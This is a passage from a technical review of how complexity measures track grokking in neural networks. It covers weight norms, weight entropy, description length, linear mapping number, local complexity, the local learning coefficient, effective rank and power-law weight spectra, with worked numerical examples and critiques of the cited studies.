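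A small example shows how the two norms can disagree. Suppose that a linear model has one training example, with feature values 2, 1 and 1 and the answer 2, and that the true rule uses only the first feature. Both of these solutions fit the example exactly:

| Weights | $\ell_1$ norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (the true rule) | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.82 |

An $\ell_1$ penalty favours the true rule, while weight decay favours a different solution. Notsawo and colleagues found the same conflict in larger problems with sparse rules. With weight decay alone, test error changed late and abruptly, but the model had not found the rule.

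They also proved that, under certain conditions on the loss and for a weak enough penalty, training first fits the data and then takes a number of further steps proportional to $1/(\alpha\beta)$ to minimise the penalty, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the solution with the smallest penalty is also the one that generalises, this delay is grokking. The Euclidean norm is therefore a good measure of progress only where solutions with a small Euclidean norm also generalise, as they often do under weight decay. Other norms can be relevant even on modular addition. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a certain type of two-layer network generalises on this task if it fits the training data and its largest absolute weight stays within a bound.

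Regardless of how a network was trained, its weight norm can also change without any change in its output. If a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1, changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the neuron's share of the squared norm from 2 to just over 100. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues make a similar point in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* by comparing a network whose weights are all 10 with another whose weights are all 1. Both are very simple, but the first has ten times the norm of the second.

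### Weight entropy and sensitivity to deleted weights

Golechha proposed three alternatives to the norm: the sparsity of activations and two measures of complexity. One of the latter is the absolute weight entropy of a layer,

$$H(W) = -\sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| \log |w_{ij}| .$$

A lower $H$ is meant to indicate that the network's output depends mostly on a few large weights. On MNIST, $H$ hardly changed while the network overfitted and then fell sharply as it generalised, whether the norm was falling or rising.

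The formula resembles Shannon's entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. But Shannon's formula applies to numbers that add up to 1, and absolute weights generally do not. Two weights are enough to show the difference. The last column gives the entropy after dividing the absolute weights by their sum.

| Weights | $H(W)$ | Entropy after dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|
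| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 4, 4 | −11.09 | 0.69 |

Three of these pairs are spread perfectly evenly, yet their values of $H$ run from 0.69 to −11.09. A true entropy of this kind can't be negative at all. In general, multiplying every weight by $c$ gives

$$H(cW) = c\,H(W) - c \log c \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| ,$$

so $H$ mixes the spread of the weights with their size. A weight contributes most when its absolute value is $1/e$, or about 0.37. If weights grow beyond that, $H$ falls even when the weights are no more concentrated than before. The fall in Golechha's run with a rising norm could therefore come partly from growth in the larger weights. Dividing by the sum first would rule this out. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) still uses the original formula and describes it as the spread of the weights' magnitudes.

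Golechha's other measure, approximate local circuit complexity, compares the network's predictions before and after setting a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero. If $P$ and $P'$ are the predicted probabilities before and after, it is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{y} P(y \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{P(y \mid x_i)}{P'(y \mid x_i)},$$

where $i$ runs over the inputs and $y$ over the classes. Suppose that there are two classes and that the deletion lowers the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.6. That input then adds 0.23 to the total. The sum grows with the number of inputs and depends on which weights are deleted, so comparisons need the same inputs and preferably an average over several deletions.

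On MNIST this quantity fell as the network generalised, so its predictions became less sensitive to missing weights. When Golechha added dropout in a further run, which encourages the same kind of robustness, the delay disappeared. This fits the idea that robustness matters for generalisation, though dropout also changes training in other ways. Despite its name, the measure shows only how fragile the computation is and doesn't identify the circuit that performs it.

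### Description length

Another measure of complexity is description length, the number of bits needed to encode the network. The weight norm gives a crude estimate of this. If each weight is encoded to a fixed precision, using a code suited to weights drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the code length for a weight $w$, in nats, is a constant plus $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The total length therefore grows with the squared norm.

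In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) use this equivalence to treat weight decay as a penalty on description length. They suggest that grokking can occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity. They found it in a linear model, though only with specially chosen starting weights, and in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models, not neural networks. In both, grokking disappeared when they removed the complexity term.

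The principle behind this is minimum description length. It favours the model $M$ that minimises

$$C(M) + H(D \mid M),$$

where $C(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $H(D \mid M)$ is the number still needed to describe the data $D$ once the model is known. A lookup table reduces the second term to zero but gains nothing overall, because the table is as long as the answers that it replaces. For addition mod 113 with 20% of the table as training data, there are about 2,550 answers of 6.8 bits each, or roughly 2.2 kilobytes. A network that takes more space than this saves nothing over a plain list of the training answers.

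In theory, $C(M)$ is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints its weights. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a random string has none much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Compressing the raw weights works badly, because they still contain random digits from the starting values and from the noise of training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore remove as much detail as they can before compressing:

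1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler one of lower rank where this saves space, keeping its largest singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions) until they make up a share $\tau$ of the total.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.5$, the weights 0.49, 0.52 and −0.01 become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$, and reject the result if it has not.
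4. Compress what is left with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the size.

Searching over $\tau$ and $\Delta$ for the smallest file that passes the check reduces the estimate by a factor of 30 to 40 compared with compressing the raw weights.

DeMoss and colleagues applied the procedure to transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division mod 113. In networks trained with regularisation, complexity rose as the network memorised, peaked, and fell as it generalised. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their complexity rose and stayed high. The size of the compressed raw weights barely changed in both cases. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large as the full procedure did, and it did not show the rise and fall in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. A flat curve may therefore only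 mean that the compression was too weak.

In their main runs, DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights and used a penalty of their own design that lowers the effective rank of the weight matrices. The compression procedure exploits both low rank and tolerance to noise, so part of the fall in complexity would be expected from the penalty alone. The networks that failed to generalise also lacked the penalty, so they are imperfect controls.

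The tolerance is also loose. With $\epsilon = 1$, a network's training loss can increase from almost zero to nearly 1, where the typical probability of the right answer is only about 37%. The file may therefore describe a noticeably worse network than the original, although the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

The main attraction of description length is that it gives a guarantee on test error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error $R$ satisfies

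$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{K + 2\log K + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the training error, $K$ the complexity and $n$ the number of training examples. With 2,550 examples, $K$ has to correspond to less than a kilobyte before the right-hand side drops below 1, and a limit above 1 says nothing about an error rate. None of the networks came close enough for the guarantee to be informative. The measure can show that a network is becoming simpler, but in these experiments it did not predict how well the network would do on the test set.

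DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the drop in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests this idea, measuring compression by the rank of the weight matrices. It reports that compression follows grokking and that forcing the weights to have low rank does not speed up grokking. At least by this measure, compression looks more like a result of generalising than its cause.

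### Linear mapping number

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) introduces the linear mapping number, which is designed to estimate how many different linear functions a network uses across a dataset. Unlike description length, which depends on the weights, this number depends on the function the network computes, so rearranging the weights without changing the function leaves it the same.

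For each pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, the procedure moves in a straight line from one to the other in 21 evenly spaced points and records the outputs. It then fits a straight line to each output and takes the average $r^2$, the squared correlation between the output and the position along the path. This average is the linear connectivity $L_{ij}$. It is 1 if every output changes in a straight line and close to 0 if the outputs curve up and back down. The values form a matrix with ones on its diagonal. If $\tilde\lambda_i$ are the absolute eigenvalues of this matrix, divided by their sum, the linear mapping number is

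$$\text{LMN} = 2^{S}, \qquad S = -\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log_2 \tilde\lambda_i .$$

With two inputs whose connectivity is $\ell$, the normalised eigenvalues are $(1+\ell)/2$ and $(1-\ell)/2$. The LMN is 1 if $\ell = 1$, because the network applies the same linear function to both inputs. It is about 1.75 if $\ell = 0.5$ and 2 if $\ell = 0$. Unlike a count of linear regions, the measure works for networks with smooth activation functions.

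Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition mod 31, composition of permutations of four objects, and bitwise XOR of two five-bit numbers. In all three tasks, the LMN fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, and its relation to test loss over this period was nearly linear, so it counts as a progress measure in these runs. The weight norm's relation to test loss was curved and more complicated.

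However, a low LMN does not by itself indicate generalisation. It is also low at the start of training, when the network is nearly linear and its inputs are strongly connected, but it has learned nothing. The result also depends on the layer from which the LMN is measured. Liu and colleagues measured it from the first hidden layer to the output. When measured from the embedding layer or the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorisation and did not reflect the later progress.

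On XOR, the LMN rose again briefly after the network had generalised, then fell, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues propose that the network was moving between two correct solutions. For each of the five digits, it can treat the four possible pairs of bits separately (5 × 4 = 20), or it can treat 0,1 and 1,0 as the same case, leaving three (5 × 3 = 15). They left checking the mechanism to later work. If they are right, two networks with equally good test accuracy can differ in complexity, and a rise in complexity need not mean that generalisation is getting worse.

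Every linear model has an LMN of 1, whatever its weights. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage over the weight norm, which can take any value in such a model. But Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in a linear model, and the model that Gning and Dohmatob solved analytically is also linear. In both models, the LMN would stay at 1 while test accuracy rose.

### Local complexity

Each neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off where its weighted sum of inputs crosses zero. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each region. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measure the density of these boundaries around the data, which they call local complexity.

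The measure uses $2P$ points around each data point, two at distance $r$ on opposite sides of it along each of $P$ random perpendicular directions. It is the number of neurons whose weighted sum is positive at some of these points and negative at others. Each such neuron has a boundary that runs through the neighbourhood. The number is computed layer by layer and averaged over about a thousand data points, usually with $P = 25$ and $r = 0.005$.

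The result depends on the radius $r$. Suppose a neuron switches on when the first input exceeds 1, and a data point has a first input of 0.9. A probe along that input crosses the boundary if $r$ is 0.2 but not if $r$ is 0.05. Scaling a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive factor, such as 2, does not change the result because the boundary stays in the same place.

In most of the networks Humayun and colleagues studied, local complexity fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The network became smoother around its training examples and sharper between classes. The second fall always began before delayed generalisation or delayed robustness. When the MNIST labels were random, a larger training set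 prolonged the rise and postponed the second fall, as one would expect if the extra boundaries helped the network memorise the labels.

Much of the evidence from image networks concerns robustness, meaning accuracy on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes), rather than test accuracy. A ResNet-18, a standard network, trained on CIFAR-10 reached its final test accuracy before the second fall in local complexity began, and only its robustness came late. Local complexity was rising in that run while the network learned to generalise, so its relation to test accuracy was the opposite of what the simplicity idea suggests.

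Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, changed the pattern further. In a ResNet-18 trained with it on the full ImageNet photo collection, local complexity kept rising with no second fall. Such networks are standard image classifiers, so good test accuracy doesn't always require local complexity to fall around the data.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) objects that the measure has settings that need tuning for each architecture and that it applies only to piecewise-linear activation functions. Humayun and colleagues observed similar dynamics with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but with GELU a sign change no longer marks the exact edge of a linear region. They say they cannot explain why the boundaries move so late. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) calls a theory of these dynamics a major open problem even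 for shallow networks.

### Local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It describes how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ becomes small, this volume usually shrinks like a power of $\epsilon$:

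$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC.

Two losses with a single weight illustrate the local learning coefficient (LLC), $\lambda$. For $L = w^2$, the loss is at most $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, and $\lambda$ is the exponent, $1/2$. For $L = w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If the tolerated loss $\epsilon$ becomes 10,000 times smaller, the interval shrinks by a factor of 100 for $w^2$ but only 10 for $w^4$. The weight in $w^4$ therefore needs less precision, so $w^4$ has the lower LLC and is simpler by this measure. The number of bits needed to locate acceptable weights grows as $\lambda \log_2(1/\epsilon)$, which connects the LLC to description length.

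If the loss of a network with $d$ weights rose quadratically in every direction, its LLC $\lambda$ would be $d/2$. Real networks have many directions in which the loss rises more slowly or not at all, so their LLC is lower. Flatness measures based on curvature are related but cruder, because they can't distinguish between losses such as $w^4$ and $w^6$, which both have zero curvature at zero but have LLCs of 1/4 and 1/6.

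No one can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a network with thousands of weights. The usual estimator samples weights near $w^*$ and measures how much higher their loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples and $\beta$ is a constant called the inverse temperature. The sampler draws $w$ with probability proportional to

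$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right),$$

where the constant $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $w^*$. To produce them, the sampler repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss, adds a pull towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. With $\gamma = 0$, the estimator gives exactly 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$.

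*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), which applies the estimator to networks that grok, describes measuring the LLC as "extremely non-trivial". The settings can change the estimate considerably. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, used $n\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 5$ for a network trained on addition mod 53, after searching for settings that gave stable values. For the loss $w^2$, these settings would give an estimate of 2/9, or about 0.22, instead of 0.5, because the pull towards $w^*$ keeps the samples too close to it. For the steeper loss $100w^2$, they would give 0.49. Estimates that use the same settings throughout a run may still show the direction of change, but their absolute values should be interpreted cautiously.

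Theory gives a reason to expect the LLC to follow test performance. For a Bayesian learner, which averages over all plausible weights instead of choosing one setting, the expected generalisation error is approximately $\lambda/n$. This result does not apply directly to grokking, because ordinary training is not Bayesian and further training steps do not add examples. In a small network trained on modular addition, however, the LLC estimated from training data alone followed test loss closely throughout the run.

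However, the weight norm did about as well. In repeated runs with almost the same settings, its curve looked much like the LLC's. A match within one kind of run therefore gives little reason to prefer the LLC, which is much harder to compute.

The LLC and the weight norm are distinct in theory. Singular learning theory expands the free energy, which determines how strongly a Bayesian learner favours a region of weights. In this expansion, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies $\log n$, while the norm affects only a term that does not grow with $n$. They also moved in opposite directions in an experiment by Hoogland and colleagues (2024), who trained a transformer to perform linear regression on examples given in its input. In some later stages of training, the LLC fell, indicating a simpler network, while the weight norm rose, indicating a more complex one. The agreement between the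 two measures on modular addition may arise only because the simpler solution to that task happens to have smaller weights.

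## Effective rank and the moment at which it is read

A weight matrix may act strongly along a few directions and barely at all along the rest, a kind of simplicity that its overall size does not capture. Effective rank estimates the number of directions along which a matrix acts strongly. It often falls when a network groks, but a value measured at the grokking step may overstate the rank of the generalising solution, because the rank may still be falling then and can end up several times lower.

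### Singular values and how to count directions

A matrix turns each input vector into an output vector. If the inputs are all the points on a sphere of radius 1, the outputs form an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts in perpendicular directions. These amounts are the singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Each one links an input direction $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$, and together they make up the whole matrix:

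$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero. It says little about a trained network, because random starting values and noise usually leave every singular value at least slightly above zero. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a version that can take fractional values. It divides each singular value by the sum of them all, treats the results as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

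$$\text{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is 1 when only one singular value is non-zero, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero ones are the same size. Some papers use the squares $\sigma_i^2$ in place of $\sigma_i$, which gives large singular values more weight. Two related measures also use squares:

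$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

For a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the measures give quite different answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Count of non-zero values | 4 |
| Effective rank, from the values | Entropy of 10/13, 1/13, 1/13, 1/13 | 2.21 |
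| Effective rank, from the squares | Entropy of 100/103, 1/103, 1/103, 1/103 | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | 103² / 10,003 | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | 103 / 100 | 1.03 |

The last three always come in this order, apart from ties. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based measure when both use the same probabilities.

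Effective ranks from papers with different conventions are therefore not directly comparable. Changing the convention can even change which of two matrices has the higher effective rank. For example, a matrix with singular values 2, 1, 0 and 0 has an effective rank of 1.89 without squaring and 1.65 with it. Its effective rank is lower than that of the matrix in the table under one convention and higher under the other.

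Multiplying a whole matrix by 10 changes its norm but none of these measures. Rescaling a single ReLU neuron, which leaves the output unchanged, can change both the norm and these measures. For example, if two neurons start with perpendicular incoming weights of equal size, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 lowers the effective rank of the incoming weight matrix from 2 to 1.36.

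### The claim that rank falls with the test loss

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, made the best-known case for linking rank to grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the modular addition table and found that the weight matrices became low-rank at the same time as the loss on held-out examples suddenly dropped. Without weight decay, neither happened within the training budget. With 90% of the table, the network generalised without weight decay, and its rank was low from the beginning of training.

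*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports a similar fall in a 12-layer network that grokked MNIST digits, a task with no known exact solution. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the inner layers had much higher rank with random labels than with true ones, but Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank solutions might also generalise.

The effective rank they plot is the entropy, rather than its exponential, divided by the matrix's full rank to put layers of different sizes on the same scale. For the matrix in the table above, this gives 0.79/4, or about 0.20.

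Weight decay alone does not lower the effective rank, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor. For example, singular values of 10, 1, 1, 1 might become 5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which have the same effective rank. The rank falls only if gradients from the training loss keep strengthening some directions while the others shrink.

Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, points out that this may fail in transformers that normalise their queries and keys, the vectors that determine which inputs attend to which. In these transformers, scaling the matrices that produce the queries and keys does not change the output. Once the network has fitted its training data and the gradient has nearly vanished, weight decay shrinks all the singular values of these matrices in proportion, which leaves the effective rank unchanged. Li instead used a nuclear-norm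 penalty, which subtracts about the same amount from every singular value. Subtracting 0.9 from each value in the example leaves 9.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank drops from 2.2 to 1.2.

### An audit of readings at the grokking step

In July 2026 Truong tested whether the fall in rank coincides with generalisation. The main experiments used a small MLP (a plain network of fully connected layers) trained on addition and multiplication mod 59. Truong measured the effective rank (using squares) of the embedding, the matrix that holds one learned vector for each number.

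Each run lasted 200,000 steps, far beyond the grokking step, with the network's total weight norm held fixed. Truong set this norm to the value that a freely trained network reaches at grokking, multiplied by a factor called the norm budget. The budget ranged from 1.00 to 1.40 for addition and from 1.05 to 1.35 for multiplication, with six random seeds for each value.

At the grokking step, the embedding's rank was still well above its final value in every setting that generalised fully, typically 3 to 5 times as high. The table also includes runs in which weight decay, not a fixed budget, determined the norm.

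| Setting | Rank at the grokking step | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, norm budget 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| Addition, norm budget 1.05 | 48 | 12 |
| Addition, slowest budget to grok | about 10 | about 4 |
| Addition, ordinary weight decay | 37 | 18 |
| Multiplication, ordinary weight decay | 35 | 18 |
| Parity, ordinary weight decay | 23 | 3 |

The top two rows show that a single measurement of effective rank can mislead. The two networks have almost the same rank at the grokking step, but one later loses three quarters of it and the other hardly any. The network that keeps its rank also never generalises completely, and its test accuracy levels off near 99%.

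The error occurs with all three formulas. In the addition runs with ordinary weight decay, effective rank at grokking was about 2.5 times its final value, the participation ratio 2.2 times and stable rank 1.4 to 1.7 times. The error was smaller in a transformer without normalisation, where the embedding's effective rank at grokking was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

Truong defined the time of compression as the first step after grokking when the rank had completed 90% of its remaining fall. The median delay between grokking and compression was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. Lowering the threshold to 80% shortened the delays to 11,500 and 10,500 steps, and raising it to 95% lengthened them to about 25,000.

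This definition can't give a negative delay, because it covers only the fall in rank that remains at grokking. A rank that dropped from 50 to 11 before grokking and then fell slowly to 10 would still show a delay, possibly a long one. The delay therefore needs to be read alongside the share of the total fall that came before grokking.

Waiting longer does not always solve the problem, because the rank can change again after appearing to settle. In some MLP runs with weak weight decay, the rank held steady at about 22 after grokking, and then the weight norm doubled and the rank fell to about 4. Truong's procedure therefore checks that the rank has levelled off before using it as a reference.

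The audit does not name any published study that reached a false conclusion by measuring rank too early. Yunis and colleagues, for example, tracked rank throughout training. Truong disputes their claim that the two events coincide.

### What sets the delay

To find out why some networks compress later than others, Truong compared three designs, all trained with ordinary weight decay. One was the MLP and one was a transformer without normalisation. The third was the same transformer with LayerNorm, a common component that shifts and rescales each vector of activations to a standard mean and spread. The comparison used the share of compression completed by the grokking step,

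$$\frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{final}}},$$

where $r$ is the embedding's effective rank. The share was 0.87 in the plain transformer, 0.66 in the MLP and 0.25 in the transformer with LayerNorm. If the rank starts at 50 and ends at 10, a share of 0.87 means that it is about 15 at grokking, while a share of 0.25 means that it is still 40.

The two transformers differed only by the added LayerNorm, so this is good evidence that it delays compression. The sizes of the shares are less certain, because the test used few seeds and stopped at 60,000 steps, and one author did the whole audit on very small networks.

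How LayerNorm causes the delay remains unclear. Truong tested whether it does so by making the network insensitive to the size of its embedding vectors, which would let the network find the right answers before the embedding has simplified. The test rescaled each embedding vector to a standard size, without the other parts of LayerNorm. The share was 0.90, about the same as in the plain transformer, so the explanation failed the criteria Truong had set in advance. The cause could still be LayerNorm's shift of the mean, its learned scaling or its use at several points in the network.

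LayerNorm also reversed the relation between effective rank and weight norm. After grokking, the rank correlation between the two was +0.70 in the plain transformer and −0.80 in the one with LayerNorm, where the embedding's effective rank fell as the total norm grew. We therefore cannot tell from a falling norm whether the effective rank is also falling.

The relation between the norm budget and the final rank was just as unreliable. In the MLP, a larger budget always gave a lower final rank, with a correlation of −1.0 on both tasks. In a transformer with the same kind of fixed budget, the correlation was +0.14 for the embedding, which is indistinguishable from zero, and +0.82 for the activations. When weight decay set the norm in the MLP, the correlation between final norm and final rank was +0.4.

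Truong withdrew one apparent pattern for a similar reason. The correlation between the budget and when compression occurred was +0.95 across five budgets for addition, but dropped to +0.29 across nine.

### Weights, activations and cause

In a larger set of transformer runs, the rank fell much closer to the time of generalisation. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* followed 29 networks without LayerNorm that memorised their training data within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons typically began to fall sharply when test accuracy was around 34%, about 1,900 steps before it reached 95%. The rank fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%.

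For transformers of this kind, "coincides" is roughly right. Yunis and colleagues largely followed the same earlier design, which may explain why they saw no long delay. The fall was also much larger in networks that grokked, averaging 60% from step 4,000 onwards, compared with 15–23% in seven networks that memorised without generalising.

By contrast, when the paper's MLP reached 95% test accuracy, its first layer had an effective rank of about 116 out of a possible 128, slightly higher than at the start of training. The rank began to fall about 6,400 steps later and dropped by only about 10%. A network can therefore generalise while its weights are close to full rank.

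Even that late fall in effective rank depended on a small constant that the AdamW optimiser adds to the typical gradient size before dividing by it. In the paper's continued training of MLPs that had already generalised, changing only this constant gave final ranks from 95 to 118.

The activations can lose rank before the weights do. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured the entropy of the activations in a transformer's last hidden layer, scaled between 0 and 1. In all ten runs, the entropy fell below about 0.61 before test accuracy reached 99%, on average 1,020 steps earlier. In a layer with 128 neurons, this threshold would be an effective rank of about 19. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) also reports that activations lost dimensions before generalisation in every task and architecture it studied.

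These results are consistent with the delay in the weights, because a full-rank matrix still gives low-rank outputs if its inputs vary in only a few directions. Other measures of structure also differ in their timing. For example, the synchronisation of a network's circuit tends to settle before grokking.

Several groups have forced the rank down to test whether low rank helps a network generalise. The usual way to cap the rank of a matrix $W$ at $r$ is to write it as a product $AB$, where $A has only $r$ columns. But *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* found that this factorisation affects training even when $r$ is too large to limit the rank.

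| MLP version | Steps to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer | 12,483 |
| First layer written as $AB$, no limit on rank | 1,667 |
| First layer written as $AB$, rank at most 32 | 4,133 |

The cap makes grokking about two and a half times slower than in the proper control in the middle row, although the capped network groks three times faster than the ordinary one. In the transformer, the finished solution needed only about eight directions of the embedding, yet capping the embedding at 8, 16, 24 or 32 directions stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. A network may need more directions to find a solution than the finished solution uses.

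Li's penalty had the opposite effect. In a transformer with normalised queries and keys, the stable rank of the matrices that produce them fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps, and test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000. With ordinary weight decay, accuracy was still below 50% at that point. The difference between a cap and a penalty may partly explain this, since a cap limits the number of directions from the start, while a penalty leaves training to determine which ones remain. Other factors must also matter, because a nuclear-norm penalty on the MLP in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* delayed grokking from about step 12,700 to 16,200. Li calls the transformer results preliminary and has not yet reported repeated runs with different seeds.

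There is better evidence that the rank of the activations matters. Truong and colleagues mixed activations during training to stop their entropy from collapsing, while keeping the weight norm the same as in ordinary runs. This delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps on average in the 28 of 30 runs that still grokked. Mixing may also disrupt learning in other ways, so the higher rank may not have caused the delay. The researchers also found MLPs whose activation entropy collapsed without any grokking, so the collapse is not sufficient for generalisation.

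### What a low rank reveals

A low effective rank means that a few directions in a matrix account for most of the sum of its squared singular values. If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, one direction accounts for 97% of that sum. For activations centred on their average, the squared singular values measure variance, so a low effective rank means that most of the variation between inputs lies in a few directions.

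Effective rank does not show which function a network computes. Shuffling the rows of the embedding in a network that has learned modular addition, so that the vector for 6 now stands for 41, for example, leaves every singular value unchanged. Every measure of rank in this section therefore stays the same, but the network now gets almost every sum wrong.

A low rank also does not show that the network makes no use of the remaining directions. Removing them and measuring test accuracy is an unreliable check, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. At step 20,000, the MLP in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* needed 65 of 128 directions to keep 99% of its test accuracy, but 122 to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. The gap between the correct output and the next largest had grown so large that the outputs could change considerably without changing any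 prediction. In the transformer, 8 to 13 directions per matrix were enough to meet either criterion.

Directions with small singular values can matter in language models too. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that in some weight matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studied the matrix that turns a model's last activations into a score for each possible next word or word fragment. In all ten models tested, changes confined to this matrix's smallest singular directions altered the top prediction more often than random changes of the same size.

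## Power-law spectra of weight matrices and the late loss of generalisation

Effective rank reduces a matrix's singular values to a count of directions. Martin and Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) instead bases a theory on the shape of their distribution, especially how slowly it falls off towards the largest values. In its current form, the theory describes each layer by a power-law exponent, $\alpha$, which should be near 2 in a well-trained layer and below 2 in an overfitted one.

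Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, applied the theory to networks trained far beyond the grokking step and discovered anti-grokking, the late fall in test accuracy. They proposed alpha and a count of "correlation traps" as warning signs that need no data. The trap count rose during the collapse on every task they tried. Alpha fell on one task and rose on another, so it is much less reliable.

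### From a weight matrix to an exponent

Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix, turned if necessary so that its number of rows $N$ is at least its number of columns $M$. Calculating alpha takes four steps:

1. Form the correlation matrix $X = \frac{1}{N} W^\top W$. Its off-diagonal entries are large where two columns of $W$ vary together.
2. Compute the $M$ eigenvalues of $X$. Each is a squared singular value of $W$ divided by $N$.
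3. Compare them with the eigenvalues expected of random weights.
4. Fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues and report its exponent.

For step 3, suppose that the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The eigenvalues of a large matrix then follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution,

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{N}{2\pi s^2 M}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = s^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{M/N}\right)^2,$$

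which is zero outside the range from $\lambda_-$ to $\lambda_+$. For a square matrix this range runs from 0 to $4s^2$, and for a 784 × 200 matrix from about $0.24s^2$ to $2.27s^2$. Eigenvalues therefore differ a good deal even when the weights are pure noise, and only those clearly above the upper edge $\lambda_+$ suggest structure.

In trained layers, the distribution often has a long tail beyond this edge. Step 4 describes the tail by

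$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} < \lambda < \lambda_{\max}.$$

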